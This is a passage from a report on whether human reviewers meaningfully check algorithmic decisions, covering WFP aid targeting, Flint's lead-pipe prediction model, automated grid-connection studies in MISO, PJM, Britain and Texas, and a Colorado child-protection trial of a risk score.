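Managers plan to connect the systems by December 2026, so that lists of selected people pass automatically into registration. That should prevent copying errors. It could also remove a chance for someone to notice a strange list, unless a named person must approve each transfer. The management response requires a verification exercise before distribution, but does not specify whether it must happen before the transfer.

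Aid agencies can also acquire decision software without deciding to. Coppi (2026) interviewed 70 people in and around the aid sector for *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* and found that algorithmic tools mostly arrive through updates and add-ons to products that agencies already use. Purchasing teams that compare prices for a fixed product will miss such changes. For example, an agency might buy a plain registration database, and a year later the supplier might add a feature that flags "suspicious" households. Staff may then start removing flagged families from the list, although nobody at the agency assessed the feature as a way of choosing recipients. Coppi advises agencies to assume that any external system may contain algorithmic tools, especially if they cannot audit it. A contract could help by requiring the supplier to announce such features and leave them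 off until the agency has tested them.

### What managers promised

In February 2026 WFP's managers accepted all four of the evaluation's main recommendations. Their response gives these deadlines for the work most relevant to review.

| Promised work | Deadline | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on handling appeals | June 2026 | under way |
| Guidance on monitoring targeting and correcting problems | September 2026 | under way |
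| Verification before distribution, and closer oversight of partners | December 2026 | under way |
| Telling communities the criteria, the reasons and how long aid will last | December 2026 | not started |
| Wider checks for duplicate registrations | December 2026 | under way |
| Identifying what targeting costs | June 2027 | not started |

The evaluators asked WFP to require offices to monitor inclusion and exclusion errors. The managers agreed, but none of the actions they listed obliges an office to measure these errors. The actions are to gather lessons from pilot countries, issue a guidance note and finish a framework for correcting problems. The 2025 assurance framework does not require offices to measure the errors either.

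The evaluators wanted WFP to turn its feedback channels, such as hotlines, into working appeal processes, and managers only partly agreed. They replied that a hotline can receive an appeal but cannot change a recipient list, so it should pass the case to the unit that can. This distinction is reasonable. Managers also promised guidance on leaving room in the plans for successful appeals, but whether an appeal can succeed will depend on how much room each office leaves.

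They also agreed to encourage offices to accept more errors early in an emergency and improve accuracy later. That makes sense when people need food within days. But an office that does not measure its errors cannot tell whether its error rate was 10 per cent or 50, or whether it has since fallen.

### What the Executive Board can see

In July 2020, five months after the targeting audit, the board considered WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General for 2019* (2020). The board's decision noted that oversight work had found no material weaknesses that would seriously compromise the agency's objectives overall. It did not mention that WFP's auditors could not confirm that food was consistently reaching the neediest people. Both findings can be true, because the decision concerned work reported in 2019 and used a threshold for the whole organisation.

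Auditors gave the board a more direct warning in a later report (WFP, 2021). They wrote that the agency did not treat the quality of recipients' data and possible inclusion errors as a full strategic risk. They added that several headquarters divisions handled the data, sometimes jointly and sometimes separately, and that progress would require proper leadership.

For years the board's main measure of success was the number of people assisted. An office can keep that number high by cutting rations. According to WFP's summary, over 90 per cent of its unconditional food aid in 2023 did not meet nutritional needs. WFP has also begun to report on nutritional adequacy, which makes inadequate rations harder to hide. Neither measure shows whether the food went to the right people.

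The 2026 summary for the board stated that WFP did not systematically collect error data, there was little evidence of systematic verification, and appeals rarely worked. Board members therefore knew enough to distrust any claim that the checks were effective. Under the draft decision, they would "take note" of the summary and the managers' response.

They would have found it much harder to identify a particular country where review was nominal, because Haiti's verification rule appears in the full public evaluation but not in the summary. Neither the summary nor the management response gives the number of people removed by verification or the number of appeals that changed a list. In the response, management promises a new performance indicator, the percentage of offices that meet a minimum budget for assessment, monitoring and evaluation. An office could meet that minimum and still run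 its checks as the Haiti office did.

A single extra figure might even mislead the board. If members asked what share of registered people verification had removed, the answer under Haiti's rule would be at least one in five, which looks like strict checking. They would also have to ask how many of those removed were ineligible.

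## Lead pipes in Flint: when officials set a working model aside

In 2018 the mayor of Flint, Michigan, and the city's contractor stopped using a statistical model that ranked homes by their chance of having a lead water pipe. Most reviewers in the earlier cases lacked the power to change even one result, but Flint's officials could set aside the whole ranking. Crews later dug up almost every pipe in question, so the effects of that choice are easier to measure than the effects of a bad ration list.

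### Buried pipes and unreliable records

A state-appointed manager switched Flint to river water in April 2014 to save money. Officials did not properly treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead leached into it from the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. In 2016 the city began a programme called Fast Start to replace service lines made of lead or galvanised steel. The figures below count both as lead lines.

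Flint did not know which homes had lead pipes. Its records consisted of more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement and a set of hand-marked maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with later observations of the pipes. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper, about a quarter had lead or galvanised steel in at least one part of the service line. In the first large round of digging, 165 of 171 homes (96 per cent) had lead in the public part of the line, although the records suggested that only 40 per cent would have any.

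Wrong guesses were expensive. Contractors received about $5,000 for replacing a line and $2,500 for digging one up and finding copper. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out, could expose a pipe for as little as $250. But it could not get through pavement, and 20 to 25 per cent of attempts failed.

### How the model chose where to dig

Abernethy and other university researchers began working with Fast Start in the summer of 2016. They had data on the city's 55,893 parcels of land, including each property's age, value and location. They also had the old records, water tests and state inspections of the pipes inside homes.

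The model had two layers. The first estimated the chance of lead in each home's line using XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The second was a Bayesian model that adjusted these estimates by area, moving those for areas with few observations closer to the city-wide pattern. Suppose crews have dug at three homes in a precinct and found lead at all of them, while the city-wide rate is 60 per cent. If the city-wide rate is given the weight of ten digs, a figure chosen for illustration, the estimate for the precinct is (3 + 10 × 0.6) / 13, or 69 per cent. After 100 digs that all found lead, it would be 96 per cent.

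The researchers proposed separate rules for replacing and inspecting pipes. Replacement crews would go to the homes with the highest predicted chance of lead. Hydrovac crews would inspect a partly random selection, weighted towards homes whose results would improve the model most. These were often homes with a predicted chance near 70 per cent. The model would be updated with the results of each round before the next one began.

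Officials chose three neighbourhoods for most of the early digs because lead seemed likely there, so a model trained only on those digs would have predicted too much lead elsewhere. The researchers therefore asked Fast Start to inspect homes across the city. Jordan's aid fund could similarly learn about its mistakes by visiting a random sample of the households it rejected.

Inspecting first can also save money. If *p* is the chance of lead, digging straight away costs an average of 5,000*p* + 2,500(1 − *p*) dollars, while inspecting first costs 250 + 5,000*p*. Inspection is cheaper when 2,500(1 − *p*) exceeds 250, or when the chance of lead is below 90 per cent. Failed hydrovac attempts would lower that threshold slightly.

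### Reported accuracy and savings

The researchers tested the model on 1,606 homes they had kept out of its training data, and it classified 91.6 per cent of them correctly. But their paper gives conflicting error rates, reporting in one place that the model caught 97 per cent of lead lines and in another that it missed 27 per cent.

The 27 per cent is probably the share of copper homes that the model wrongly flagged. If 77 per cent of the homes had lead, as in the paper's cost example, a model that caught 97 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the rest would classify about 91.5 per cent of homes correctly. It would flag 81 per cent of all homes, which matches the share the paper reports.

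The savings come from a simulation in which the algorithm chose the order of work for about 6,500 homes whose pipes crews had already identified. Unnecessary replacement visits fell from 18.8 per cent to 2.0 per cent. The average cost of each successful replacement, including inspections and wasted digs, fell from $5,818 to $5,196. Across 18,000 planned replacements, that would save about $11 million.

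Flint had fewer lead lines than that. According to state totals in WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026), crews replaced 11,600 and cut and capped another 1,380. At the same saving per line, the total would be about $8 million. The simulation also left out the time crews spend moving around the city.

The researchers had made a larger error in November 2016, when they estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines needed replacing. They had little data from outside the worst neighbourhoods at the time. Officials could have cited that estimate as a reason to distrust the model in 2018, but they gave other reasons.

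### The fall in 2018

In late 2017 the city awarded a $5 million contract to AECOM, a large engineering firm, to speed up the programme. AECOM planned to find and replace 6,000 lead lines a year. Alexis Madrigal's article *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019) gives the results before and after the change.

| Area and period | Homes checked | Lead lines found | Share with lead (%) |
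|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, to the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5 |
| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9 |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 95.7 |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 3.8 |

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued the city over its water, gives matching rates of about 70 per cent and under 15 per cent in *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019).

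The fall from 70 to 15 per cent overstates the damage, because the lead was running out. By the start of 2018, crews had already found 6,228 of the roughly 13,000 lead lines they would ever find, so at most about 6,750 remained. Even with perfect predictions, they could have found lead at no more than 64 per cent of the homes they checked that year. The model was also not the only reason for the success in 2017. Madrigal reports that the earlier team generally followed its predictions, but Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that it had less influence over which homes got replacements than over which got inspections.

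The ward figures are better evidence because they cover the same months and the same contractor. The model's predictions of where the lead was were still accurate, but AECOM's crews did the fewest digs in the Fifth Ward, where it had predicted lead at about 80 per cent of homes, and the most in the two wards where it had predicted the least.

Madrigal argues that if the city had kept using the 2017 method, it might have removed nearly all the remaining lead pipes during 2018. This may be optimistic, since some owners refused access for years, but the city probably left thousands of households waiting longer than necessary.

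### The officials' reasons

Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every council ward. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, said the administration did not want to explain to a council member why a ward had no work. Weaver also wanted crews to dig at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents had complained when crews dug at a neighbour's house and skipped theirs.

In mid-2018 the city learned that hydrovac inspections had missed lead in some lines that looked like copper, because the small holes exposed too little of the pipe. Weaver switched to full excavation, which she called a 100 per cent guarantee, although it cost several times as much. The programme now aimed to excavate at every active water account. Wong said that officials would otherwise have to ask residents to trust a computer model, which residents would not do.

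After what officials had done to their water, people in Flint had good reason to want someone to look at the pipe. But at least one resident disagreed with Wong. Arthur Woodson told a council meeting that the city should have been using the model (Water Online, 2019). His comment and Wong's impression are both weak evidence of what residents as a whole thought.

Most of these reasons support digging everywhere eventually, which the city could have promised while starting with the homes most likely to have lead pipes. The problem with hydrovac inspection was a reason to change how crews checked pipes, but not which homes they visited first. Only the demand for visible work in every ward conflicted with the ranking, and the city could have met it by reserving some digs for low-risk wards. If it had spread 1,000 of the 2018 digs across those wards, about 9,500 would have remained for the homes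 most likely to have lead. Choosing the 1,000 at random would also have tested the model in places where it predicted copper.

AECOM may also have lost the model partly because of a bad handover. The previous team's contract ended in October 2017 and AECOM's was not signed until 28 December, so the two teams never overlapped. Wong said AECOM received only a heat map of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's designers, said his team had offered a database with a score for every address. He said in a court declaration that Wong had not answered five emails Schwartz sent between January and May 2018.

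### What the city should have written down

Officials who set aside a whole ranking should record their reason, what they expect to lose by it, and a date for checking the result. Dimple Chaudhary, a lawyer for NRDC, complained that Flint could not explain how it was choosing areas to dig. A signed note from early 2018 would have given her an explanation and shown whether anyone had decided to drop the model or had merely failed to obtain it.

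In Flint, the reason might have been that every ward should see work under way. Officials could have used the model's predictions to estimate how many fewer lead lines crews would find as a result. To take an invented example, if the city moves 1,000 digs from a ward where the model predicts lead at 80 per cent of homes to one where it predicts 5 per cent, it should expect to find 750 fewer lead lines, leaving 750 households with lead pipes until crews return. Weaver could still have judged that delay acceptable for the sake of treating the wards alike, but the council would have known how many households it was likely to affect.

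The city could have set the check for the end of March, or after the first 300 digs in any ward. At the rate crews were finding lead in the Second Ward, they would have found about 11 lead lines in 300 digs. Officials would then have had to change course or give a reason for continuing, months before the plaintiffs and the state forced a decision.

A log of individual overrides would not have revealed the problem. It compares each decision with the software's output, and there was no output to compare after AECOM dropped the ranking. The city could therefore have reported zero overrides for all 10,531 homes. Field studies can measure the quality of case-by-case overrides, but that is a separate matter.

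### Back to the model, and the end of the work

The city returned to the model under pressure. The state said it would suspend its reimbursements to the contractors, and the plaintiffs relied on a 2017 settlement that a federal court enforces. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the parties agreed in February 2019 that crews would dig first at up to 5,200 addresses with the highest predicted chance of lead, with limited exceptions, and that the city would report its progress every month. The city planned to dig at all the remaining homes afterward, so residents with copper pipes would still get the certainty Weaver had wanted for them, but after the people more likely to have lead.

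City data in NRDC's *Flint Forever Changed the Way America Thinks About Drinking Water* show 263 replacements from 1,239 digs (21 per cent) between the start of 2019 and 7 March. This is little evidence about the return to the model, because the court did not approve the new terms until 26 March.

A better ranking could not solve the programme's other problems. The city missed further deadlines, and the plaintiffs went back to court six times in six years, according to NRDC's *Flint Finishes Lead Pipe Replacement in Historic Milestone*. In March 2024 the court found the city in contempt. The state then took over the remaining work and, in 2025, finished what the settlement required.

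Some lead lines remained because the settlement excluded vacant homes and let owners refuse, as Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements* explains. The city later replaced about 500 more. It removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to Michigan EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026). The same day, crews cut off water to the last property whose owner would not allow an inspection.

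Of the 31,930 addresses where crews dug, 18,950 had copper. Because the city eventually dug almost everywhere, the model could prevent few excavations, and its main value was getting crews to the lead pipes sooner.

### Physical checks under the federal rule

Other American cities might not dig up every pipe to find out what it is made of. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule in 2024 that requires water utilities to list the material of every service line, and most have until the end of 2037 to identify the unknown ones. In a leaflet on predictive models, EPA (2025) declined to endorse one identification technique over another. Its non-binding guidance, *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (August 2026), encourages utilities to use such models, including AI, if the state regulator approves. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that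 environmental activists fear the guidance gives utilities work-arounds that could delay replacement.

The rule requires utilities to check predictions by inspecting pipes. As EPA (2024) explains, a utility starts with the lines it has listed as non-lead and sets aside those with firm evidence, such as a record of installation after lead pipes were banned. It then inspects a random sample of the rest, checking each pipe at two or more points. The sample ranges from a fifth of the lines in a small system to 384 lines in the largest. If the utility finds lead, it must tell the state where the line is and which method misclassified it. It should also determine with the state whether the whole method is unreliable.

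These checks can catch a model's exclusion errors, which are lead lines wrongly listed as copper. Crews would otherwise have no reason to dig them up. The same checks apply to human judgement. In an example from the 2026 guidance, a water operator with 23 years' experience signs a statement that he has never seen a lead line in his system. The regulator accepts the statement, but the utility must still inspect a random 20 per cent of its lines.

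Finding no lead lines in a sample does not prove that a system has none. If a utility with 60,000 lines to validate inspects 384 and finds no lead, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.8 per cent are lead, which could still mean up to about 470 homes. A neighbourhood of 300 homes would get about two inspections, so inspectors could easily miss a small cluster of lead lines. EPA suggests that utilities using statistical models can sample neighbourhoods separately, which would make such clusters easier to find.

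Refusals can also distort the sample, because the utility must replace any line it cannot reach with another chosen at random. This could hide errors, as with hard-to-find households in Jordan.

Utilities that inspected enough pipes while testing a model before November 2027 can ask the state to waive the later check, so that they don't have to dig twice. But the state should make sure that the utility did not also use those inspections to train the model, because a model usually looks more accurate on data it was trained on.

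The American Water Works Association, a trade group for utilities, is challenging the rule, and EPA defended it at a federal court hearing on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). Even if the court upholds it, most utilities have until the end of 2034 to carry out the inspections, seven years after their baseline inventories are due. If a model lists a household's lead pipe as copper in 2027, the household could drink from that pipe for seven years before anyone checks it.

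## Electricity grid connections: automated studies and engineers' checks

Engineers who decide whether a power plant can join the grid have to predict how the network will behave years later, when it will include plants that haven't been built yet. Until then, they can mostly only check one calculation against another, whereas Flint's crews could test a prediction by digging up the pipe.

A company that wants to connect a wind farm, a battery or a data centre applies to the grid operator and joins a queue. The operator uses the queue to allocate scarce room on the existing lines and to divide the cost of new equipment. If one company pays too little, other companies or households may pay the difference. Partly because of this risk, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, ordered six regional operators in June 2026 to defend or change their rules for large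 users of power (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026).

### How an interconnection study works

The operator first checks the application, the developer's right to use the site, and the technical data. Engineers then build a computer model of the future grid, including other projects in the queue. Getting such a large model to produce a stable solution often takes a team of engineers and much manual work, according to a case study by Pearl Street Technologies (2023), which sells software for this task.

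The next step is a power-flow simulation, which calculates how much electricity runs through each line. Engineers repeat it with one line or transformer out of service at a time, because the grid has to keep working when one fails. They record a constraint wherever a line would carry more than its rating or the voltage would leave its permitted range.

Suppose a line can carry 500 megawatts (MW) and would carry 460 MW in the worst case without any new projects. Project A would add 30 MW to that line, B 20 MW and C 5 MW. The total would be 515 MW, so the line needs an $11 million upgrade. If the operator divides the cost in proportion to each project's contribution, A pays $6 million, B $4 million and C $1 million.

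If C withdraws, the line still carries 510 MW, and A and B must split the million that C would have paid. If B withdraws instead, the flow falls to 495 MW and nobody needs the upgrade. One company's decision can therefore change another's bill by millions, and the operator has to rerun the study. Engineers also have to choose the upgrade, since a new line, a stronger wire and a different transformer may each solve the problem at a different price.

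The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, studies connection requests in three phases. Developers get a firmer estimate of their costs in each phase and can withdraw between phases. The last phase takes about 60 days, and negotiating the connection agreement takes about 108 more, according to Westphal's *Accelerating the interconnection process with advanced software and automation*.

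### SUGAR at MISO

MISO automated the first phase because it had too many applications. According to ESIG, an association of grid engineers, the capacity in several recent annual batches approached or exceeded peak demand on MISO's whole grid, and MISO wanted to finish the process within a year. Starting with the 2022 batch, it has used Pearl Street's SUGAR (Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables) software.

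Pearl Street Technologies executive David Bromberg told FERC that the company's SUGAR software would turn months of work into a single-day study, according to pv magazine USA's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024). In *MISO-Pearl Street Collaboration*, the company said it would automate steps that were "engineering judgment-heavy". An engineer's check matters most in those steps, so there has to be good evidence that SUGAR handles them well.

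MISO tested SUGAR on the first phase of its 2021 study, which it had already completed with older software. SUGAR found more than 99 per cent of the constraints the older software had found, Westphal reports, and MISO made further checks during the 2022 study. MISO concluded that SUGAR was an effective alternative to its earlier simulations, according to RTO Insider's *MISO*.

This is a better test than most of the aid and insurance systems in earlier sections received before they affected anyone. But if the older software had found 1,000 constraints, SUGAR could have missed up to nine and still matched more than 99 per cent. One of the nine might be the line that A, B and C must pay $11 million to upgrade. The percentage also leaves out any constraints that only SUGAR found, which could make a developer pay for an unnecessary upgrade. And as with the prediction models in Lebanon, both programs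 could share an error in their data.

MISO's specialists still do some of the work themselves. According to answers ESIG (2025) published after a webinar, SUGAR does not automate the studies of how the grid behaves just after a fault, which usually come in later phases. SUGAR is also meant to replicate MISO's existing process, so it leaves out any uncertainty that the process left out.

The published comparison measures how often two programs agree, not how often an engineer found a SUGAR result wrong and changed it, so it cannot show whether the engineers' review is real or nominal. Older studies have a similar gap. *MISO DPP 2017 February West Area Phase 2 Study* (Zhu, Brown and colleagues, 2019) carries six names and lists the dates of three versions. The list shows that results from a neighbouring grid were added to the second version, but it contains no corrections to the software's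 output. To fill the gap, MISO would have to keep the original result beside the engineer's version, with a reason for each change.

Faster software has not removed the delays either. MISO's 2022 and 2023 batches fell behind schedule again while it worked to produce results with the new process, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. In a May 2026 response to a complaint, MISO told FERC that its new technology was producing study results in record time (MISO, 2026). Both accounts may be right, because simulation is only one cause of delay. MISO's *Definitive Planning Phase Schedule* lists late cost and design information from transmission companies among the reasons for earlier delays, and faster software does not make that information arrive sooner.

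### PJM and Tapestry

PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in the eastern United States, has started by automating application paperwork. In April 2025 it announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a Google-backed grid-software project, to shorten the review of new applications (PJM, 2025). According to Power Magazine, the tools are meant to take in applications and verify their data automatically. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes Tapestry's plan to also merge dozens of databases and tools into one model of PJM's network.

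Tapestry claims that its software processed 811 applications in under an hour, or less than 4.5 seconds each on average. The gentic.news report of this claim gives no accuracy rate. Cigna's doctors spent even less time on each insurance claim, in what was supposed to be human review. If PJM's staff spent ten minutes checking each of the 811 applications, they would need about 135 hours, and the quality of the review would depend on whether they had that time. PJM wrote in its 2025 annual report that each project requires extensive study by its staff, but this describes the full study and does not show how closely they check what the intake software accepts or rejects.

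A single model of the network would prevent some copying errors, but it would also remove a chance to notice mistakes, such as when two databases list different ratings for the same line. WFP's plan to connect its systems involves the same tradeoff.

### Great Britain's readiness test

Great Britain changed who gets a place in the queue. Projects had generally kept the place they got when they applied, even if nobody was ready to build them. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved new criteria from the National Energy System Operator (NESO). To get a confirmed connection date, a project now generally has to fit the government's plan for clean power and be ready, which usually means the developer has secured enough land. Some projects that were already well advanced have protections.

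Readiness is easier to check than a power-flow result, because a reviewer can read a lease, but the value of the check depends on how many leases reviewers read. If 1,000 developers declare themselves ready and 50 of them have no valid land rights, a reviewer who opens 100 files at random will find about five false declarations. That is enough to show a problem, but about 45 other developers will keep places that should have gone to somebody else. Reviewers have to open every file to correct the queue. Software can help by comparing all the site maps and flagging any two developers who claim the same field.

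A developer can take a dispute over the terms of its connection offer to Ofgem. This protects a company that was refused a place more than it protects one queuing behind a rival, because the company in the queue has probably never seen the rival's lease.

### The Texas audit

Texas paused its queue for grid connections in August 2026 so that officials could check the applications. Large users had asked the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the record demand. Data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requested capacity. ERCOT was about to start Batch Zero, a single study that would divide the available capacity among many projects at once. According to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*, the study would replace most of a system in which ERCOT assessed projects one at a time.

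On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit data centres before letting them connect. He complained that some had not answered an earlier state survey about water and power, according to Power Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). ERCOT had already planned some audits, as ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports, but the order changed the timetable and added requirements.

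For several of the conditions, developers had only needed to attest that they complied. In its audit plan, ERCOT (2026) listed documents that could support these attestations.

| Condition | Original proof | Examples of further proof |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment with long delivery times | Developer's attestation | Purchase orders, delivery schedules |
| A customer who will use the power | Developer's attestation | Binding contract or electricity service agreement |
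| A building contractor | Developer's attestation | The contract |
| Financial security | Confirmation by the grid company | Letter of credit, bank statement |
| Control of the site | Deed, lease or option | Site design |

ERCOT planned to verify every large project that it had conditionally included in Batch Zero but that was not yet connected. It would visit only some of the sites, chosen from those due to connect before April 2027. It had to tell developers about any inconsistency and give them a reasonable chance to explain. It would disqualify projects that failed verification or whose developers did not reply.

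In September ERCOT conditionally included 362 projects totalling 194.3 GW in the study and excluded 373 totalling 302.2 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The audit could find projects that had been wrongly included, but not those wrongly excluded. Excluded developers had to rely on a separate dispute process. They were still better placed than the households missing from a village list, because they knew they had been excluded and could afford lawyers.

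ERCOT also let developers request exceptions to the entry rules by submitting a letter and supporting documents. It received 41 requests and did not plan to advance 27 of them, including 21 from developers without the required study. It would consider 11 others, mostly about the deadline for financial security. These requests give ERCOT the kind of evidence about its rules that Australia lost when it stopped allowing overrides in aged care.

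Developers submit technical models to show how their equipment will behave on the grid. According to its plan, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18 per cent acceptable at first, so roughly 238 needed correction. Developers had 24 days to fix them. This is good evidence that checking improves the inputs to a study, although a model's deficiency could be anything from a missing file to a serious error. The figures don't show how well anyone checks the study's results.

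A second review covered data centres' effects on nearby communities. Its survey had more than 250 questions and ended with the developer attesting that the answers were accurate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). By early December, 95 per cent of projects had responded. That is a high rate for a state that had struggled to get such data, but it does not show that the answers are accurate. ERCOT asked developers for permission to publish their answers, and only six projects had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Neighbours will therefore be unable to check most developers' answers against what they know about local wells.

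Outsiders had already proved useful in environmental permitting. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to pause permits for data centres as well. In October two campaign groups noticed and reported that some construction permits were still going through, apparently because the automated system had kept clearing applications after the policy changed. The agency said it suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

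The environmental agency resumed permits by 16 November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting the community information. ERCOT had not yet reported its findings. By 28 November, no public sign had appeared that the pause on grid connections was over, and at the start of December ERCOT still had to file its two reports, due on 10 December. The pause also delayed 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency mines that had needed only ERCOT's final approval in August. Even projects that pass the audit may wait longer, because Abbott lost re-election and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium.

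### Who can afford a rival study

A developer who doubts an operator's result can hire engineers to repeat the study. In Pearl Street's 2023 case study, the engineering firm Ulteig used SUGAR to rebuild MISO's study model and compared the result with MISO's own process. Pearl Street argues that a replicable process lets developers anticipate their results. PJM offers a screening tool, Queue Scope, but warns that it checks only for overheating equipment, not for voltage or stability problems, and that its accuracy is not guaranteed.

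If a rival study costs $100,000 (an invented figure), project A has good reason to buy one before paying $6 million for an upgrade. It can then bring the operator a specific error to correct. If they still disagree, a US developer can generally ask the operator to file the agreement unsigned and let FERC decide. Lambert (2026) reports in *Cycle Schedule Update* that developers in one PJM group signed agreements for 74 projects and withdrew six, while PJM was filing seven unsigned. We can't tell from these counts why the seven had not signed, or whether any had paid for their own study.

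Rival studies are a strong check on bills that are too high, because developers will pay to show that they have been overcharged. A developer has no reason to report that its bill is too low, so mistakes that shift costs to other people may survive. A rival study that uses the operator's model can also repeat that model's errors, and small developers may be unable to afford a study.

The family with the donated roof has no comparable option. It could not afford an engineer to recalculate its poverty score, and even one who worked for free would need the formula and the data. Jordan's aid fund would not publish all of its indicators or their weights. An aid agency could give applicants some of what developers buy by publishing its formula or, where that would invite cheating, by letting an independent body rerun it. It could also pay that body to investigate doubtful cases. Like ERCOT, the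 agency could tell applicants about an inconsistency and hear their explanation before rejecting them, so that the family could explain the roof while there was still food to give out.

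## Field studies of whether reviewers improve decisions

To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, researchers have to compare the results with what would have happened without the reviewers or without the software. Aid agencies and grid operators rarely have the records this requires. Child-protection offices and bail courts are easier to study, because hospital and court records show what happened to many people after a decision.

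### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county, where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county cannot visit every family and investigates about 30 per cent of reports. Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning, go through the new reports, look up each family's history and talk until they all agree.

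Software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The risk was under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. The score depended mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up. It left out the new allegation, which only the workers knew about. Workers saw the score without an explanation or a recommended decision, and they were free to ignore it.

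Before the trial, workers practised on examples that showed why they should not rely on the score alone. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the county should not investigate if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills randomised households into two groups. The team could see scores for households in one group, while the same screen showed none for the other. A household stayed in its group if it was reported again. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children. When a score was available, teams wrote it down at least 73 per cent of the time.

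People made the decisions in both groups, so the trial directly tests the effect of giving decision-makers a score. It does not directly test whether human judgement improves on the score alone.

### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills tracked the children in statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. By comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations above the rest on the index. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower with the score, at 0.13 per child rather than 0.17. The share of children with extreme harm, defined as the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample, was about 0.6 per cent with the score and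 1.5 per cent without it.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the score had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would arise by chance 4.6 per cent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5 per cent. For injuries alone, the figure is 6.8 per cent. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them, and they had not planned the test for extreme harm. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or on removals to foster care.

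Two other findings make chance a less likely explanation. All six kinds of visit became less common, and when a fault kept a team from seeing a score it should have had, the children fared about as well as those in the control group. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool at another agency, but their trial was inconclusive because the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small to detect effects on children.

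Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller when teams had the score, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how a statistics command handled their data.

In the trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

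### Investigations did not follow the score

Teams did not investigate more families, or more high-scoring ones, when they could see the score. With or without it, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, but seeing the score changed which children they chose. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams could see the score, compared with 6 per cent when they could not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if teams had seen the score, which suggests that it made them better at recognising who was safe.

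One likely reason is that the score predicts how much danger a child is in, while a team needs to know how much a visit would help. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent risk of serious harm, but an investigator visited last month and another visit would lower the risk only to 38 per cent. A second child has a 15 per cent risk, which a visit would lower to 7 per cent. The team should visit the second child, despite the lower score. In the Colorado county, investigators had seen 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

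In their meeting notes, teams with the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but word counts from uneven notes are only rough evidence of what people were thinking.

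If the county had judged the tool by how closely teams followed it, it would have concluded that they were ignoring it.

### Could the score have replaced the workers?

The law did not allow the county to let the score decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children in the control group with the highest scores. Where the teams had made the same choice, hospital records showed the result. For children whom only the teams chose, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the software. For children whom only the score would have chosen, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

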